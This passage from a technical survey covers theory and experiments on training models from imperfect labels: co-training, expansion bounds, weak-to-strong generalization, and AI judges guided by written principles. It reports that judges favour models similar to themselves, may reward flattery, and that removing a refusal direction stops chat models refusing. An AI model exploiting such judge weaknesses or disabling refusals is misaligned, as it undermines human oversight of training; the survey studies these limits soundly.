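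With equal numbers of positives and negatives, accuracy is $(C + 1 - F)/2$. It improves while $C(1-C)$ exceeds $F(1-F)$, which is equivalent to $C + F < 1$ when $C > F$. After that, the correct labels have almost no examples left to spread to while the wrong ones are still spreading, so accuracy falls. Accuracy peaks when the classifiers label half of all examples positive, so a developer who knows the true proportion of positives has some idea of when to stop.

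They tested this on artificial graphs with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view, each linked to three clusters in the other view. When 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the links led to the wrong class, accuracy rose and then fell, peaking roughly where they had predicted from their analysis.

### When neither view settles the answer

Expansion replaces independence, but Balcan and colleagues still mostly assume that each view is sufficient for a perfect classification. That's unrealistic for preferences, since people disagree with each other. Sridharan and Kakade (2008), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-view Learning*, require only that the views be redundant:

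$$I(Y; X_2 \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon_{info} \quad \text{and} \quad I(Y; X_1 \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon_{info}.$$

A theorem covers the case where one view adds little information about the target $Y$ once the other is known, even if both together leave $Y$ quite uncertain. It shows that a learner can then consider only pairs of predictors that mostly agree. If the worst possible loss is 1, this restriction increases the loss by at most about $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{info}}$, where $\varepsilon_{info}$ bounds the added information, apart from any error due to the limits of the predictors themselves. Unlabeled data can rule out the pairs that disagree, so fewer human labels are needed to choose among the rest. But if the two views are identical, $\varepsilon_{info} = 0$ and unlabeled data rules out nothing useful, because any predictor agrees with itself. Redundancy can therefore replace sufficiency,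 but the views must still differ in some way for one to help train a predictor on the other.

### Neighbors in place of a second view

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, apply expansion to learners with a single view. An example's neighbors take the place of its second view. Two pictures might be neighbors, for instance, if some small alteration of one matches some small alteration of the other. Write $N(V)$ for all the neighbors of a set $V$, and $P_i$ for the distribution of examples in class $i$. The class has $(a, c)$-expansion if every $V$ with $P_i(V) \le a$ satisfies

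$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}.$$

With $c = 5$, for example, any set that makes up 2% of the class has neighbors that make up at least 10% of it.

The learner trains to match the pseudolabels and also to give neighbors the same answer. The theorem requires the labeler to be wrong on a share $\bar a$ of less than a third in every class, and sets of up to that size to expand by a factor of more than 3. Let $c$ be that factor or $1/\bar a$, whichever is smaller, and let $\mu$ be the share of examples that an allowed alteration can move into another class. Then

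$$\text{learner's error} \le \frac{2}{c-1} \times \text{labeler's error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

If the labeler is wrong on 10% of each class, with $c = 9$ and $\mu = 0.1\%$, then the learner's error is at most about 2.7% (2.5% + 0.2%). When $c$ is barely above 3, the bound is no better than the labeler's 10% error.

The proof uses shared errors, the examples that labeler and learner both get wrong. With the same numbers and $\mu = 0$, if the learner copies wrong labels on 2% of all examples, those examples and their neighbors make up at least 18% of the data. The labeler is wrong on only 10%, so at least 8% of the data are neighbors with correct labels. The learner has to give these neighbors the same wrong answers, which contradicts their labels. It also contradicts the wrong labels it did not copy, which are another 8%. It therefore disagrees with at least 16% of the labels, while a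 learner that was always right would disagree with only 10%, so training to match the labels favors correct answers over the labeler's mistakes.

This argument fails without the consistency requirement, because a flexible learner could copy every wrong label and still answer correctly on all the neighbors, as happened with the ironic reviews. The requirement penalizes each copied mistake, and expansion determines how large the penalty is.

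Wider neighborhoods increase $c$. For a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, Wei and colleagues calculate an expansion factor of 1.5 with one neighborhood size. When the neighborhoods are three times as wide, they calculate a factor of 6 for small sets. Wider neighborhoods are also more likely to cross into another class, which increases $\mu$.

Expansion is a property of all the examples that could occur, and it usually isn't visible in a training set. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with BigGAN, an image generator. For misclassified pictures, they searched the generator's possible outputs and found correctly classified pictures close by. The nearest correctly classified pictures in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. The search supports the expansion assumption for those misclassified pictures but does not establish a value of $c$ for the whole distribution.

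### Correcting labels and filling in missing ones

A labeler can also leave some examples unlabeled, as happens when a developer discards a judge's uncertain verdicts. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two ways a learner can then outperform its labeler. Pseudolabel correction means that the learner is more accurate than the labels on the labeled examples. Coverage expansion means that it also does well on the unlabeled ones. The theory was partly a response to experiments in which strong language models outperformed the weaker models that labeled their training data.

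Their bounds relax Wei and colleagues' conditions by requiring the learner to agree with only most of an example's neighbors, and by requiring expansion only for sets that the learner could actually get right or wrong. They also measure expansion between two particular sets. For correction, $c$ measures expansion between the correctly labeled examples and the mislabeled ones, and it can be useful even when it is below 1. If a consistent learner is right on 90% of the correctly labeled examples and $c$ is 0.85, it must also be right on at least 76% of the mislabeled ones.

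For a learner that is fully consistent, and subject to some limits on how badly it fits the labels, their first theorem reduces to

$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement with labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the labeler's error rate on examples of the same class.

They tested this on film reviews with a very crude labeler that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The learner was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers. Paraphrases served as neighbors. For negative reviews, the formula gives 0.12 + 0.11(1 − 1.27), or 9%, and a tighter version of the theorem lowers this to 5%.

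| Labeled reviews | Labeler's error | Measured $c$ | Tighter bound | Learner's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The theory correctly distinguished the class whose labels the learner fixed from the class whose labels it didn't. On reviews without a label, the learner's worst error rates were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, so two words were enough for it to learn something about reviews that contained neither.

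This depended on the learner's representation. A classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", matching the labels perfectly but being useless on reviews that contain neither word. SentenceBERT already places texts with similar meanings close together, so a linear classifier on top of it tends to classify those texts the same way without being trained for consistency.

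The measured values of $c$ are less certain than the error rates. Checking every possible set is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues trained many classifiers and took the lowest expansion they found. They could have missed a set with lower expansion. They also needed the true labels to create suitable neighbors, because they had GPT-4 paraphrase a sentence to include the *correct* one of the two words.

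Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, ask which examples let a learner surpass its labeler. They divide the patterns in data into easy ones, which the labeler can use, and hard ones, which only the learner can. Some examples contain both. The labeler gets most of these right by using the easy pattern, and the learner can use them to learn the hard pattern and then apply it where it occurs alone. For example, a review might begin "Terrible book, I missed my stop twice" and end "I loved every page." A labeler that misses the irony might still label the review positive because of the ending, and the learner could use that label to learn that the opening is praise.

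In this account, examples with only the easy pattern don't teach the hard one, however many there are. Shin and colleagues estimate which examples contain both patterns without using true labels. They assume that the labeler is unsure about examples with only the hard pattern, and look for examples it labels confidently whose representations resemble those of the unsure ones. The method would miss the labeler's confident mistakes. For example, a labeler that reads ironic reviews literally could be confidently wrong about all of them.

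### Neighbors of a response

In AI feedback, a neighbor of a labeled pair of responses is another pair that should get the same verdict for the same reasons. It could be the same pair in different words, a similar pair written for a similar request, or the same pair in reverse order with its label also reversed.

Similar wording alone is a poor definition. "How do I get into my neighbor's wifi?" and "How do I get into my wifi?" differ by one word, but a refusal is the better answer only to the first. Examples this close to a boundary count toward $\mu$, and the bound multiplies their share by more than 2. If they made up 2% of the data and $c$ was 9, they would add 4.5 percentage points to the error bound. Paraphrases are safer, although a paraphrase of a medical answer can change the advice by dropping one qualification.

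The reward-model training described earlier has no term that makes the model consistent across paraphrases. Any consistency must come from the pretrained network, as it did with SentenceBERT. A language model probably has a good deal of it, but the theorems require consistency in the regions where the judge makes mistakes.

A judge of values is confident and wrong when, for example, it gives 0.95 to a response that people would reject on reflection. Balcan and colleagues' theorem assumes that this never happens, a condition no actual judge can satisfy. It also assumes that each pair has one right answer, which is doubtful for pairs on which annotators disagree.

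The neighborhood theorems allow a judge to be confidently wrong, provided its mistakes have enough correctly judged neighbors. A judge misled by an odd phrase will probably get a paraphrase right, and a consistent learner can then correct the mistake. But a judge that mistakes flattery for kindness will likely make the same mistake in every paraphrase, so its errors form something like the second ring, which correct labels never reach. A flattering response that also contains an obvious falsehood might link these errors to correct labels, because the judge would reject it for the falsehood. But the learner could just as easily attribute the rejection to the falsehood alone, especially if the judge keeps rewarding flattery everywhere else.

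None of these papers measures expansion on preference data, so for AI feedback it is still an assumption. Their evidence comes from generated pictures and film reviews, where the correct label is rarely in dispute.

Lang and colleagues' method suggests a way to test for expansion. A developer would collect pairs that people have ranked, find those the judge ranks differently, and write paraphrases that people still rank the same way. The judge's accuracy on those paraphrases would give a first indication of whether its mistakes have neighbors it labels correctly. For the full test, the developer would train many learners on the judge's labels and look for the set of examples with the worst expansion. Both tests require human preference labels, but only for a sample of pairs.

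## How far labeler and learner must differ

Suppose a model gives a film review a 70% probability of being favorable and then trains on its own prediction. The size of the update depends on the gap between the model's probability and the label's. If the pseudolabel is the pair of probabilities, 70% and 30%, there is no gap and the model doesn't change. If the pseudolabel is the likelier answer, "favorable," the gap is 30 points, and training pushes the probability toward 100% without changing the answer. Over many such reviews, a model that was right 70% of the time is still right 70% of the time, but it is now almost certain of every prediction.

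A generator that trains on everything it writes doesn't learn anything either. If it writes response $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, its average update is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Sampling noise moves the model a little, but in no particular direction. Training moves it in a consistent direction only if something favors some responses over others for reasons that the generator's probabilities don't already reflect.

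These calculations treat each example separately. In a real network, training on one review also changes the answers to similar ones, so labels can spread between similar reviews if the data expand. Without that expansion, the labeler has to differ from the learner.

### Two learners with the same input

Wang and Zhou (2007), in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms*, proved that two learning algorithms can improve by training on each other's labels without a second view of the data. They can read the same input if their predictions differ enough.

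Suppose the labeler's error rate is at most $a$. The learner has trained on $l$ human-labeled examples, which is enough for an error rate of at most $b$. It then retrains with $u$ pseudolabels from the labeler added. Let $d$ be the share of examples on which the labeler and the retrained learner disagree. With high probability, and under some restrictive conditions on $l$ and $u$, the retrained learner's error is at most

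$$b - \frac{u}{l}\,(d - a),$$

or zero if this is negative. The bound improves when $d$ is larger than $a$.

The proof counts conflicts between classifiers and labels. A perfect classifier conflicts with none of the human labels and with at most about $ua$ of the pseudolabels, which are the labeler's mistakes. A classifier with error rate $e$ conflicts with about $le$ human labels and $ud$ pseudolabels. Training picks the classifier with the fewest conflicts. A bad classifier that disagrees with the labeler more often than the labeler is wrong has more conflicts than the perfect one, so it isn't picked. The theorem adds a margin of $lb$ conflicts to allow for an unrepresentative sample, which gives the formula above.

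For yes-or-no labels, the condition has a simple meaning. If two classifiers have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and share errors on a fraction $s$ of examples, their disagreement is

$$d = e_1 + e_2 - 2s.$$

If $a$ is the labeler's actual error rate, $d > a$ means that $s$ is less than half the learner's error rate, so the labeler has to be right on more than half of the examples that the learner still gets wrong.

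Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, replaced the conditions on sample size and worked out how different the two classifiers must be at the start. Their theorem guarantees that both improve in the first round if their disagreement exceeds the larger of $e_1 + e_2/2$ and $e_2 + e_1/2$. This means the errors they share must be less than a quarter of each one's errors. The earlier pair of independent classifiers, with error rates of 10% and 20%, disagree on 26% of cases, just above the required 25%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.26, they would disagree on only about 20%. No pair whose errors correlate above 0.25 can meet the condition, and the average correlations that Gorbett and Kohli found between language models ranged from 0.26 to 0.39.

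Training can still succeed when the condition fails, though success is no longer guaranteed. Wang and Zhou's own experiments succeeded despite being far from meeting the condition. They used only the text of Blum and Mitchell's course pages and paired a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, with either a small neural network or naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence. The results below are averages over 20 runs of 50 rounds each.

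| Human-labeled pages | Partner | Partner's initial error | Initial disagreement | SVM's error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Neural network | 13.9% | 1.8% | 13.7% → 12.3% |
| 12 | Naive Bayes | 13.3% | 6.9% | 13.7% → 9.7% |
| 36 | Neural network | 11.8% | 3.6% | 11.3% → 9.9% |
| 36 | Naive Bayes | 9.7% | 7.5% | 11.3% → 8.7% |
| 60 | Neural network | 10.1% | 3.8% | 10.0% → 8.7% |
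| 60 | Naive Bayes | 8.1% | 7.6% | 10.0% → 7.8% |

The comparison with 12 labeled pages is the cleanest, because the two partners were about equally accurate. The SVM gained 4.0 points from the partner that differed more and 1.4 from the other. In the larger sets, naive Bayes was also more accurate, which could explain part of its advantage. By the formula for $d$, the SVM and naive Bayes initially shared roughly three quarters of their errors, not a quarter, so the theorem requires far more difference than these learners needed. One likely reason is that the theorem assumes each classifier labels random examples, while in the experiments each labeled its most confident ones.

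Training also shrinks the difference between labeler and learner. Before retraining, the learner already has as few conflicts as possible with its old labels. The retrained version can't fit those labels any better, so it must fit its partner's new labels at least as well as the old version did. On average, then, its disagreement with that partner cannot rise. If pseudolabels vastly outnumber human labels, the learner becomes a copy of its labeler, with the same error rate. In the 12-page experiment, disagreement between the SVM and naive Bayes fell from 6.9% to 3.1%. Wang and Zhou suggest stopping when disagreement levels off, which a developer can check without true labels. In this experiment, that rule would have stopped training after 15 rounds, with the SVM's error at 10.6%.

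Wang and Zhou (2010), in *A New Analysis of Co-Training*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for co-training to succeed when the classifiers are never confidently wrong. Until every example has a label, one classifier must always be able to label at least one example that the other cannot. This is weaker than expansion, which requires a minimum share of such examples.

### When disagreement measures the gain

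In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested a labeler much weaker than its learner. They fine-tuned small language models such as GPT-2 on a task, had them label new examples, and fine-tuned GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 outperformed its labeler on a variety of tasks, though it did worse than when trained on true labels. The gain was larger when GPT-4 disagreed more with its labeler, and extra training terms that reduced imitation of the labeler improved the results.

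Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this pattern into a theorem about numerical scores. Let $T$ be the true scores, $W$ the labeler's and $L$ the learner's, and let $D(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between two sets of scores. Then

$$D(L,T) \le D(W,T) - D(L,W).$$

The learner's error is at most the labeler's error minus the disagreement between the two, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. The theorem assumes that the learner finds the best fit to $W$ among the scoring functions available to it. This set must contain the truth and be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. The set is convex, for example, when training changes only the last linear layer of a pretrained network.

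Suppose the data consist of two paraphrases of one response, and both deserve a score of 6. The labeler gives them 9 and 5. The learner can't tell paraphrases apart, so it has to give both the same score. The score that best fits the labels is 7.

To draw this, put the first score on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. The learner's possible scores are the diagonal line through (6, 6) and (7, 7), and the labeler is the point (9, 5) below it. Training drops a perpendicular from the labeler to the diagonal and lands on (7, 7). The truth is further along the diagonal at (6, 6), so the three points form a right triangle, and Pythagoras gives the result:

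- The labeler's error is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5.
- The misfit is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4.
- The learner's error is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1, which is 5 − 4.

With a general convex set, the angle at the learner's point can also be wider than 90 degrees, which makes the learner's error even smaller. It cannot be narrower, because then moving the learner's point slightly toward the truth would bring it closer to the labels while keeping it inside the set, and the learner would not be the best fit.

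Suppose instead that the second paraphrase dropped an important qualification, and the true scores are 8 and 4. The labels, the learner and the misfit are unchanged, but the labeler's error is now 1 and the learner's is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5. The learner's error is now 4 higher than the labeler's instead of 4 lower, because the true scores are no longer equal. Charikar and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations when they swapped the two models' roles. The misfit then predicted how much accuracy the learner lost.

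If the closest function available to the learner has an error of $\varepsilon$, the bound includes an extra term proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This term is small only when $\varepsilon$ is very small, since the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. A developer can measure misfit without any true labels, but needs some true labels to find out whether the misfit is a gain or a loss.

In the simulations that met the assumptions, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. Charikar and colleagues also trained a network to predict properties of molecules, using labels from each of eight smaller networks. They tried to pick the best resulting model by choosing the one with the smallest difference between the labeler's error and the misfit. This worked on two of three datasets. On the third, the chosen model's error was 5.0, while the best available was 3.8. Some of the differences, which were supposed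 to be upper bounds on the model's error, were negative, so the extra terms were clearly not small. In a test closer to AI feedback, language models scored school essays on six criteria, and the trend between misfit and gain was largely the same.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also covers learners whose functions do not form a convex set, by averaging several of these functions, with an error term that shrinks as more are averaged.

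The theorem guarantees no gain when the learner can reproduce the labeler exactly, because the best fit to $W$ is then $W$ itself and the misfit is zero. A reward model that starts from the judge's own weights is probably close to this case. It may still improve on the judge if training stops before it fits the judge's mistakes, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

### Where a difference can come from

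Networks with the same design and training data can differ because of their random starting weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, explain this with data in which each class has several features, any one of which is enough to recognize it. A car, for example, has wheels, headlights and windows. Most pictures show all of them, but some show only one. The starting weights make a network respond slightly more strongly to one feature than to the others, and training widens the difference. Once this feature classifies most of the training pictures correctly, too little error remains for the network to learn the others. It memorizes the remaining training pictures and fails on new ones that lack the feature it learned.

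A network can improve on a labeler of the same design that started from different weights. Suppose each class has two features, 10% of pictures show only one of them, and the labeler learns only one feature per class. The labeler is then wrong on about 5% of new pictures. A second network with different starting weights has an even chance of learning the other feature for any given class. If it also trains on the labeler's probabilities, which carry traces of the feature the labeler used, it can learn both features for about half of the classes, and its error falls to about 2.5%.

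This does not transfer easily to a language model that labels its own data. The learner usually starts from the labeler's weights, or from the same pretrained model, so it inherits the same features. A larger learner might have features that its labeler lacks, as in Shin and colleagues' account of easy and hard patterns, but it needs suitable data to use them. In their simulation, a learner given very few examples containing both patterns could fail to learn the hard pattern and even get worse at the easy one.

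Separately trained models also share many errors, a pattern Kim and colleagues found again in a larger set of 349 models. Some of the overlap comes from models being closely related. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those.

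*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a specialized field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this to shared errors, though giving weaker models an equal vote would also lower the vote's accuracy. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting did not always select the correct answer.

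### Similarity and gains in language models

To test whether difference between models predicts gains from training, researchers need a measure that doesn't confuse similarity with accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

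$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, and $c_{exp}$ is that probability for independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8, and every question has four options. Then $c_{exp}$ is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they agree 75% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.28. A $\kappa$ of zero means they agree only as often as independent models would.

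Goel and colleagues then fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The learner gained more on tasks where it was less similar to its labeler, a statistically significant correlation. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the dissimilarity between the models caused the gains. But it agrees with the SVM experiment, where the learner stayed the same and only its partner changed.

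In another experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge tends to accept mistakes that it shares, so training on its labels would reinforce them.

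Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues did. If this continues, labels from other strong models will contain less and less information that a strong learner lacks. Both results come from questions with a fixed correct answer, so the trend could differ for judgments about which response people would prefer.

A 2026 experiment comes closer to comparing no difference with some difference directly. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models, from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, answer mathematics questions in turn. Each saw the previous answers, and the last answer $y_N$ served as the reference. For every other response $y_i$ to a question $x$, the method computes how much the response raised its author's probability of writing the reference:

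$$r_i = \log p(y_N \mid x, y_i) - \log p(y_N \mid x).$$

Each model then trains on its own response with weight $1/(1+e^{r_i/3})$, and the last model trains on the reference at full weight. The order changes in each of five passes through the data. Averaged over the three models and three benchmarks, the changes in accuracy were:

| Training | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each model on its own answers | +0.2 points |
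| Majority answer among sampled responses | +0.5 points |
| Peer-predictive self-training | +3.2 points |

Training on a model's own answers did almost nothing, as the calculation for zero difference suggests. Learning with peers did better in all nine cases, but results varied by one to three points between runs, so some of the individual differences could be due to chance. The training questions came from the benchmarks, without the answers, so the gains might be smaller on new questions.

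The weighting probably doesn't explain the gain. A response with $r_i = -3$, which makes the reference less likely, gets a weight of 0.73, and one with $r_i = 3$ gets 0.27. Since each model trains to repeat its own response, the weighting most strongly reinforces the responses that least support the reference, including wrong ones. The useful information more likely comes from the answers that models write after seeing their peers' work.

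The gains also leveled off. Qwen's accuracy on one benchmark peaked at 35.2% after three passes and ended at 33.8%. Feng and colleagues found that the generation-verification gap shrank by 26% to 40% over the same training. This gap is the improvement available from having a judge pick the best of a model's responses. Once it has shrunk, they expect further passes over the same data to add little, much as co-trained classifiers stop improving once they become alike.

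### Difference has to come with accuracy

If difference were all that mattered, random labels would be a good choice. Suppose a learner is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and consider four possible labelers:

| Labeler | Accuracy | Disagreement with learner | Accuracy on learner's mistakes | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the learner | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Equally accurate, error correlation 0.39 | 80% | 20% | 49% | 88% |
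| Equally accurate, independent errors | 80% | 32% | 80% | 80% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The learner can learn nothing from the coin, although the coin disagrees with it most. The copy is as accurate as the independent labeler, but it is wrong on every question the learner gets wrong. Only the independent labeler is right most of the time both on the learner's mistakes and on everything else. As in Blum and Mitchell's theorem, training on its labels could correct the learner's mistakes without losing the answers the learner already gets right. The correlated labeler, with Kohli's average correlation between judges, is right on 49% of the learner's mistakes. That figure is an average, so the labeler could still help with some kinds of mistake.

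In one of Wang and Zhou's 2007 experiments, on a dataset of chess endgames, the two learners disagreed often, mostly because one was much less accurate. With 130 human-labeled positions, the SVM had an error rate of 8.7% and naive Bayes 18.2%. They disagreed on 17.2% of positions, far more than on the course pages, and naive Bayes was wrong in almost four out of five of those disagreements. After 50 rounds, naive Bayes's error rate had fallen to 12.8%, while the SVM's had risen slightly to 9.0%.

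When a model judges its own responses, its judgments must be correct on most of the comparisons where it is more likely to generate the worse response.

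## Judging by a written principle: when a model judges better than it acts

A judge that shares the generator's weights differs from the generator only in its prompt. In Young's linear model, a written principle in the prompt adds to the labels information about human values that the language model barely uses in its ordinary writing. This could explain how changing only the prompt lets a model judge better than it acts.

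### Three directions in one model

Young starts from the model's internal representation of a response, a list of numbers $h$. The inner product $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how far $h$ extends in a direction $v$. Three directions matter:

- The true value direction, $v^*$. A response's value is $\langle h, v^* \rangle$ plus noise for whatever the representation leaves out.
- The generation direction, $w$. The log-probability that the model writes a response is $\langle h, w \rangle$ plus a constant for each prompt.
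- The constitution direction, $v_c$. The judge's score is $\langle h, v_c \rangle$, and the difference between two scores determines how likely the judge is to prefer one response.

Training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\lambda s}$ and rescales. Here $s$ is the judge's score, and $\lambda = 1/\tau$ is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker. In the linear model, this replaces $w$ with $w + \lambda v_c$. Let $S$ be the true value, and let $\mathbb{E}$ average over the responses that the old model writes to a prompt. The new model's average value is then

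$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[S e^{\lambda s}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda s}]} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[S] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[S s]}{1 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[s]} \approx \mathbb{E}[S] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(S, s).$$

For small $\lambda$, training therefore helps if the covariance is positive, meaning that responses with above-average scores tend to have above-average value, and does harm if it is negative. The derivation doesn't require a linear representation, and Young proves the same condition for curved value functions and curved judge scores.

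In the wifi example, suppose a refusal is worth 1, a harmful answer is worth 0, and their scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. The covariance is 0.25 × 2.2, or 0.55, for a generator that writes the two equally often, and about 0.002 for one that already refuses 999 times in 1,000.

Young gives a two-dimensional example. The true value direction is (1, 0). The generation direction is (0.1, 0.995), so what the model writes barely depends on true value. The principle evokes (0.95, 0.31), which is close to the true direction. With $\lambda = 1$, the new generation direction is (1.05, 1.305), or (0.63, 0.78) after scaling to length one. Its component along true value rises from 0.1 to 0.63. If responses vary equally in all directions, with variance 1, the average value rises by about 0.95.

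According to the abstract, training helps when the constitution direction correlates with true values better than the generation direction does. The theorem requires only a positive covariance. In this example, a judge that scored responses along $w$ itself would still raise average value, though by about 0.1 instead of 0.95. So the advantage of judging over generating determines how fast the model improves, not whether it improves or gets worse.

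Training on a judge's labels can make a model worse even when the judge's direction is close to the true one, because the covariance also depends on how the model's responses vary. Suppose the same judge labels responses that differ little in safety (a standard deviation of 0.1) and a lot along the second dimension, say thoroughness (a standard deviation of 1), and that more thorough responses tend to be less safe, with a correlation of −0.5. The covariance between the judge's scores and safety is then 0.95 × 0.01 − 0.31 × 0.05, or −0.006. Training on these labels makes the model slightly less safe, even though the judge gives safety three times the weight of thoroughness. Training also changes how responses vary, so the same judge's labels can help at first and do harm later.

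### The same condition as a choice between two responses

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) derive a matching condition for judges that compare pairs. A response's reward is the probability that it beats another response from the current model. They prove that the covariance between this reward and true quality is half the average gain in quality from writing two responses and keeping the one the judge prefers. That gain is the generation-verification gap for two responses, so a positive gap implies that a small training step helps.

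The gap also equals the average difference in quality between two responses multiplied by how far the judge's accuracy exceeds one half, where the accuracy weights each pair by its difference in quality. If two responses differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge is right 70% of the time regardless of the difference, the gap is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04.

The weighting matters a great deal for safety. Suppose 80% of pairs differ in quality by 0.05, and the judge gets 90% of them right. The other 20% differ by 0.8, perhaps because one response contains something dangerous, and the judge gets 35% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 79%, but keeping the response it prefers lowers average quality by 0.008. Agreement with human labels, the usual measure of a judge, would not show this loss.

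### What the linear model assumes

Young argues that a principle can evoke a direction closer to true value than the one the model writes by because only a small share $\eta$ of pretraining text concerns values. The component of $w$ along $v^*$ is therefore about $\eta$. The constitution is directly about values, so the direction it evokes has a component close to 1, and the gap is about $1 - \eta$. But the result assumes that the constitution's component is close to 1, which is most of what needed explaining. Young acknowledges that the theory can't predict from a constitution's text which direction it will evoke.

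The paper has no experiments of its own. Its best indirect support comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Young reports that the direction also exists in base models, before any safety training. This suggests that pretraining encodes something about harm that base models don't use when they write. Neither result shows that a written principle activates that direction in a judge, or that the direction matches what people would want in less obvious cases.

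A principle can also evoke a harmful direction. In Young's example, a principle that evokes (−0.8, 0.6) changes the generation direction to (−0.40, 0.92) after scaling, and the model comes to favor unsafe responses. The theorem that such constitutions exist again assumes its key premise, that some prompt evokes a direction opposed to true value. That is easy to believe, since pretraining text includes forums that endorse manipulation and violence. Only someone with access to the training pipeline could introduce such a principle deliberately. Young considers accidents more realistic and gives examples of innocent-sounding principles, such as asking for authenticity or for a model that isn't "preachy."

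Some qualities are best in moderation, such as formality, assertiveness or the amount of detail. If value peaks at some level $t$, a principle that asks for more helps a model below $t$ and harms one above it. Young regards this as a limitation, because no fixed direction always means "better." Bai and colleagues' overtrained assistant, with its stock reassurance, may have gone past the peak. A principle can't be treated as a single direction in such cases, but the covariance condition still holds if the judge's score can also peak in the middle, as a real judge's might when its principle asks for the right amount of detail.

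When there are several values, even a well-intended principle may improve one at the expense of another, for example by making a model more helpful but less safe. If helpfulness and harmlessness are 60 degrees apart in the representation, a third of all directions in their plane improve both. At 120 degrees, only a sixth do. These shares indicate how precisely a principle has to be aimed to improve both values, but they aren't probabilities, because principles aren't random directions.

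The theory also limits how much a judge can improve on a random choice. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between true value and the best possible readout of the model's representation. Always choosing the truly better of two responses would gain 0.56 standard deviations on average over choosing at random. The best judge gains $\rho$ times as much, or 0.45 if $\rho$ is 0.8. Young proves this only for a choice between two responses, assuming bell-shaped noise. Even with a perfect representation, a judge would fall short of this limit if no wording of the principle evoked the right readout.

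Lee and colleagues found that larger labelers matched human preferences more often, but the trained models differed much less. Young cites the first result as support for the ceiling, but describes it as a difference in "alignment quality" rather than in agreement with human preferences.

Lee and colleagues also varied the judge's instructions, which comes closer to testing what a principle contributes. The short version essentially asked which response was better, and the detailed version resembled the guidelines that human annotators receive. For the largest labeler, the detailed version raised agreement with people by 1.3 points on summaries and 0.7 on harmlessness, but lowered it by 0.2 on helpfulness. The choice of labeler changed agreement on summaries by 15 points. These results fit Young's view that the weights supply most of the information about values and the prompt only draws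 it out. They also suggest that the judge's agreement with people comes mostly from being asked to compare responses, and that the details of the principle add little on such familiar tasks.

### When judging is easier than searching

A model could also judge better than it writes because finding a good response is a hard search problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this account sharpening. Their simplest judge uses no principle or prompt and scores a response by the log-probability the model gives the whole response.

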